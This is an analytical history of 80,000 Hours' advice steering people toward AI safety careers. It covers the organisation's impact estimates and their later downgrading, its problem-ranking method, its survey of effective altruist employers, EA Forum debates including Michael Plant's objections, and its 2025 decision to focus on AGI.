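In early 2018, several leading people in AI safety told 80,000 Hours that a technical researcher should be able to get into one of the world's top three doctoral programmes in machine learning. Wiblin's page had suggested the top 20. The staff eventually settled on the top ten but remained unsure, so some people coached in 2017 were following advice the staff would no longer have given. The staff were not confident enough in the new standard to tell these people to change their plans, and thought a machine learning degree would also prepare them well for AI policy, engineering or earning to give.

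In 2018 the staff downgraded seven earlier changes they had rated 10, and the number of new changes rated 10 fell from 50 to 38. 80,000 Hours attributed some of the fall to stricter rating. It also recorded ten new changes rated 100, as many as in all previous years combined.

A more serious correction followed in 2019. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top career changes in the 2018 review for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the recorded changes by a factor of two. When the staff checked their own records, five changes rated 100 or more failed their new standard. They had recorded 21 such changes by the end of 2018.

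The staff concluded that they had too readily credited themselves with changing people's long-term direction, especially when the person already had ties to the movement, which often helps people change careers anyway. This applies to the 2017 results, because most of the people they coached that year were already somewhat involved. If the 2017 estimate was also twice too high, the $55.8m becomes about $28m, which is still nearly five times the full cost. That cost is doubtful too, since the staff also decided that their estimates of opportunity cost were confused and had probably made the organisation look too cost-effective. They developed two new evaluation systems to replace the points, one of which examines the most valuable changes in more depth.

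Even so, Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported that the organisation had probably produced more plan changes in 2017 than in either 2018 or 2019, when its budget was larger. He had lowered his estimate of plan changes per staff member by 20% for 2018–2019 and raised his estimate for 2016–2017. His leading explanation was that the website's rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had reached many suitable people for the first time, which could happen only once. If so, that is another reason to credit the introductory articles with part of 2017's success.

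In his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd still ranked 2017 first. He hoped 2022 would turn out better, but did not expect to know for a few years.

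## How was the focus defended, and what did EA Forum readers say?

80,000 Hours' claims about the value of moving into AI safety hold only if AI is one of the world's most pressing problems. The staff ranked problems by adding up their scores for scale (how many people a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money and effort already go into it) and solvability (how easy it is to make progress).

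The scores were logarithmic, so two extra points meant a tenfold increase, and adding scores was equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A problem of modest size could therefore rank highly if hardly anyone worked on it. In 2017 AI scored 15 for scale, mainly because it might cause human extinction.

### The case for preventing extinction

In *The case for reducing existential risk*, Todd (2017) shared 80,000 Hours' main article on the subject with the EA Forum on 1 October. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article, so some of its figures may date from after 2017.

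The current version, 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, starts with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Together these are very unlikely to pose more than a 1 in 300 chance of extinction per century. Nuclear war is probably a greater danger, and engineered viruses and AI could be worse still. The staff based their AI estimate on a 2017 survey of 350 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 75% chance that machines would outperform people at all work tasks by the end of the century. They also gave a 5% chance that the result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 4%.

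80,000 Hours put the total risk of extinction over the next century at more than 3%. With a population of ten billion, this means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause. But most of the case concerned people who do not exist yet. The astronomer Carl Sagan had calculated that if humanity lasted ten million years, about 500 trillion people were yet to be born. Anyone who gives those people even a little weight will find it hard to rank another problem above extinction risk. Future people also can't vote or buy things to defend their interests, which 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* still uses to explain their neglect.

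AI stood out for its neglectedness, as the staff estimated that the world spent about $10m a year on AI safety research, compared with $1bn on preventing extreme pandemics and over $300bn on climate change. They conceded that extinction risks did worse than global health on solvability, because global health has decades of evidence on what works.

The staff also made the argument counting only people alive at the time. If $100bn lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would save 100 million people at $1,000 each, while the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, saved a life for about $7,500. 80,000 Hours called its own figure an informed guess. The comparison would reverse if the same money lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, because each life would then cost $10,000. The article also cites a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 per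 life, which the staff thought too pessimistic because Lewis assumed a total risk of only 1%.

### What employers said a recruit was worth

Even if AI was the top problem, it might have needed money more than people. The main evidence that it needed people came from 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), a survey published in November. Its 38 respondents were usually senior staff, and most came from 17 organisations. Most answered at a leaders' meeting in Oakland in August.

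The staff asked them to imagine that a typical recent recruit had been unavailable to them or anyone else for another three years, and to say how much money they would have needed to receive that day to make up for the loss.

| | Senior hire | Junior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $1.0m | $0.25m |
| Average | $7.6m | $1.2m |
| Average without one outlier | $3.6m | |
| Average weighted by organisation's size | $12.8m | $1.8m |
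| Weighted average without the outlier | $4.1m | |

The averages are much higher than the medians because some respondents named sums over $10m for a senior recruit. Organisations also rated their shortage of talent higher than their shortage of funding, at 2.5 compared with 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. On average, weighted by organisation size, they thought that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more.

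Respondents gave two reasons for not offering higher salaries, even though they valued people so highly. One thought that raising pay by 50% might bring in 10% more recruits, but would raise total costs by about 30% because existing staff would need the same rise. Others said there were hardly any suitable people.

80,000 Hours warned that many people had probably answered from gut feeling, and that several had inverted one answer, giving 1/x instead of x. It added that an organisation has already vetted and trained its recent recruits, so a new applicant is worth less to it than a recent recruit.

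The leaders most wanted people with good judgement and wide knowledge (41 votes across two questions), followed by generalist researchers and managers (33 each) and experts on government and policy (29). Machine learning expertise got 23 votes, the same as operations, so the answers did not show a particular shortage of AI researchers.

The survey gave more support to the focus on the future. Respondents compared four donation funds, and the median respondent considered the long-term future fund ten times as cost-effective as the animal welfare fund and twenty times as cost-effective as the global development fund. In a separate survey of 1,450 people in the wider community, 41% had named poverty as their top priority.

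When 80,000 Hours posted the results on the forum, Jacy Reese of the Sentience Institute, who had taken part, objected to treating the sample as the movement's leadership. By Reese's count, 14 respondents worked for organisations that supported the movement or worked across causes, and 12.5 for organisations concerned with the far future, but only three worked on poverty and 1.5 on animals. (One institute was counted as half far future and half animals.) The sample included nobody from charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation.

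Wiblin answered that he had looked for organisations founded or led by people who identified strongly with effective altruism, and that the bed-net charity did not fit. He also pointed out that the nine respondents who compared causes for a living had voted similarly, with 5.75 votes for the long-term future and 0.25 for global development. This answers part of the objection, but Reese had also raised the problem of groupthink. If two leaders favour the far future because both accept the same calculation of how many people might live in it, their agreement adds little support beyond that calculation. Reese suggested asking leaders to weigh the individual arguments, which would have shown how many independent reasons they had.

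### Plant's objection

The main dispute over the ranking had taken place in July. In *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2017) complained that effective altruists presented the movement as a way to help the poor when many of them thought AI or the far future mattered more. He thought newcomers who discovered this later might feel deceived.

Plant thought that 80,000 Hours had recently become more open about its priorities, but he disliked how it chose them. He argued that its ranking made sense only on total utilitarianism, which aims for the most happiness over the whole of history and so counts creating happy people as a gain. On a "person-affecting" view, improving people's lives is good but creating happy people is not, so most of Sagan's 500 trillion people do not count.

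He wanted organisations that introduce people to the movement to say which problems matter most under each of several moral views, without endorsing any one view. He argued that even a convinced utilitarian should want this, because a movement known for one answer drives away the people best placed to criticise it. He added that many of those who stay are hoping for jobs, so they have a reason to say what employers want to hear.

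Todd replied the same day that 80,000 Hours had stated its own view since 2014 and offered a quiz that re-ranked the problems according to a reader's values. He added that the staff were not sure of total utilitarianism, but that someone who gives it a 50% chance of being right should still place significant value on the future.

He then argued that AI would rank near the top even for people who cared only about those alive now. If there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives in their lifetimes, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance of disaster is 1%. For 7.5 billion people, that is 75 million expected deaths, or one to two million a year. AI would then score 12 for scale instead of 15.

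A loss of three points means that the problem has shrunk to about a thirtieth of its former size. AI would stay near the top because it is so neglected. By the organisation's estimates, the world spent at least 25,000 times as much on the global poor as on AI safety research, a difference of almost nine points. Todd's conclusion therefore holds on his assumptions, but the ranking then depends on how little others spend, which can change quickly.

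Plant added a correction to his post on 10 July. He admitted that he had been wrong about when 80,000 Hours made its view public, and noted that it had a quiz. He still did not think the quiz made the organisation inclusive, because it chose a favourite theory and offered the alternatives as an afterthought. He added that if moral uncertainty was the reason everyone should care about the future, 80,000 Hours ought to say so on its website.

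Todd also cited informal polls at the organisation's workshops, in which over 90% of people valued future generations. Plant suspected that the staff had asked whether to prevent one person's suffering next year or a hundred people's in a century. That question would test whether people care less about suffering that is further in the future, but the dispute was about whether it is good to create extra lives. Plant expected few philosophy students to choose creating 200 happy people over relieving the suffering of 100 living ones.

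Their last disagreement was about Plant's own position, which combined a person-affecting view with the Epicurean belief that death is not bad for the person who dies. On this view, a disaster that suddenly killed everyone would hardly matter, and mental illness would matter a great deal. Todd estimated that 150 million years of healthy life were lost to mental illness annually, and that the sickness in a repeat of the 1918 flu would take away an expected 2.5 million. He called this a factor of 300, though his figures give 60. He had also assumed that each patient lost half a healthy year, but Plant pointed out that flu lasts about two weeks. Correcting for this raises the factor to nearly 800, which is probably too large for the greater neglectedness of pandemics to offset. Plant was right about what followed from his views, but Todd could not think of anyone else who explicitly held both.

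One commenter noted that global poverty had been the most popular cause in the community surveys of 2014, 2015 and 2017, so a movement that led with poverty might not be misrepresenting its members. The commenter added that the other causes together had more supporters than poverty did. Readers gave this comment 21 points and Todd's first reply 17. Another reader asked which moral outlooks were reasonable enough to include, and observed that very few philosophers defend purely person-affecting views.

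### A quiet December

The announcement of the annual review drew much less discussion, with a score of 10 and six comments. Four were part of the exchange on whether employers could have hired someone else. In the other two, a reader asked what the ratings meant and Todd explained them. The only mention of AI was this reader's guess that a change rated 1000 might be a top mathematician moving from working on nothing to AI safety.

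This doesn't show that readers approved, because the forum summary was mainly about coaching and plan changes and mentioned AI as one focus among several. Forum readers did discuss AI careers elsewhere. Carrick Flynn's discouraging September post on AI policy scored 56 and drew 28 comments.

The staff were more critical of the focus than their readers were. In the review, 80,000 Hours wrote that it might put people off effective altruism by concentrating on too few careers and causes. Some people had told the staff that its style might repel the most analytical readers. Sensational headlines often doubled traffic from Facebook in tests, but the staff decided to accept fewer views, stop using memes and write in a more balanced tone. They also knew that being rejected for coaching put some people off, but saw no way to avoid this entirely.

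To keep people from burning out in overly competitive fields such as AI safety research, the staff tried to say clearly who would suit the work. They also recommended that people test their fit through steps, such as a master's degree in machine learning, that would leave them with other options.

Another risk was that unqualified people could do harm in AI policy and make it harder for others to coordinate. In response, 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on expertise, screened coaching applicants more carefully, and included ways not to help in its article on extinction risk.

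### Job-seekers and the reputation for AI

Complaints about competition became prominent in 2019, though they mostly concerned jobs at effective altruist organisations. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, written under a pseudonym, describes 20 unsuccessful applications in twelve months for positions in work on the long-term future, movement building and grantmaking. The writer had constantly heard that the movement was short of talent, and imagined employers now explaining that "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The writer would have applied more selectively and looked elsewhere sooner had they known the odds.

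Although one person's applications can't establish how hard these jobs were to get, they show how readers could misunderstand the talent survey. An employer may value its latest recruit at $1m and still reject nearly everyone who applies. 80,000 Hours had written that such jobs were not for everyone, and that a candidate only slightly better than the next-best candidate would add little. In April 2019 it attached a note to the survey saying that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it was more useful to name the particular skills a problem needed. It later admitted that it had not made clear enough how many valuable jobs existed outside the movement, and added more of them to its job board.

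The fear of appearing too narrow also proved justified. In November 2019 a forum post described the organisation as interested only in moving people into AI safety. A few months later Brenton Mayer, who had joined as a coach in 2017, asked several highly engaged community members what they thought the staff believed, then asked the staff. The community members overestimated how much the staff valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, by a factor of two to five. 80,000 Hours accepted that it had given this impression from about 2017 to 2019. It published broader lists of careers and problems, and released a podcast episode airing doubts about the movement's focus on AI. By July 2022 it thought it had probably overcorrected, and that its recent articles understated how much AI mattered.

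### The decision of March 2025

80,000 Hours' 2025 announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, went much further than anything in 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The staff thought it plausible that companies would build it by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They thought there was limited time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed, and they had too few writers and researchers to cover even AI safety well.

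80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but stopped planning new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. It raised the standard for listing other jobs on its job board and planned to do more headhunting for AI roles. It still covered pandemics and nuclear weapons where they overlapped with AI. The staff called the decision a bet that might fail.

Forum readers noticed this time, and by April the 80,000 Hours post had a score of 228. Scores from 2017 are not directly comparable, because the forum was smaller then. The highest-rated comment, at 185, came from a reader called Rockwell, who thought the new work valuable but was sad to lose the old organisation. Rockwell would have preferred a separate organisation for AGI, arguing that no newcomer could quickly replace an adviser on many causes that had built up trust over thirteen years. Cody Fenwick replied for the staff that a separate website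 was still possible, but that the existing one did not convey how urgent they thought AI was.

Zach Groff, who worked on AI full-time, was also disappointed. He thought the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to one. Nick Laing criticised the tone of the announcement, which he thought made a considered decision look careless. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, agreed that she should have done more to show that the staff had weighed the costs. Another criticism was that 80,000 Hours now regarded the search for the best cause as finished. Koehler replied that every organisation has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

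Some of the arguments had hardly changed since Plant's post. One commenter wrote that people can worry about a disaster that might kill everyone they know without caring about the distant future. Michael Dickens agreed, but thought that making such disasters the top priority probably did require caring about the distant future, because work against factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term. Todd had used his figure of 75 million deaths to dispute much the same point in 2017.

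The staff's main new argument was that human-level AI might arrive sooner. In 2017 they had cited researchers who saw a 50% chance of it within 45 years, which left time for a student to do a doctorate first. By 2025 they were planning for the possibility of AGI in five years.

The staff's attitude to losing readers had also changed. Groff cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have joined a movement that did not focus on their top cause. In 2017 the staff had listed putting people off among the risks they tried to reduce. Koehler now accepted that the audience might shrink, and thought it was worth losing readers to tell people how urgent the staff believed the problem was.
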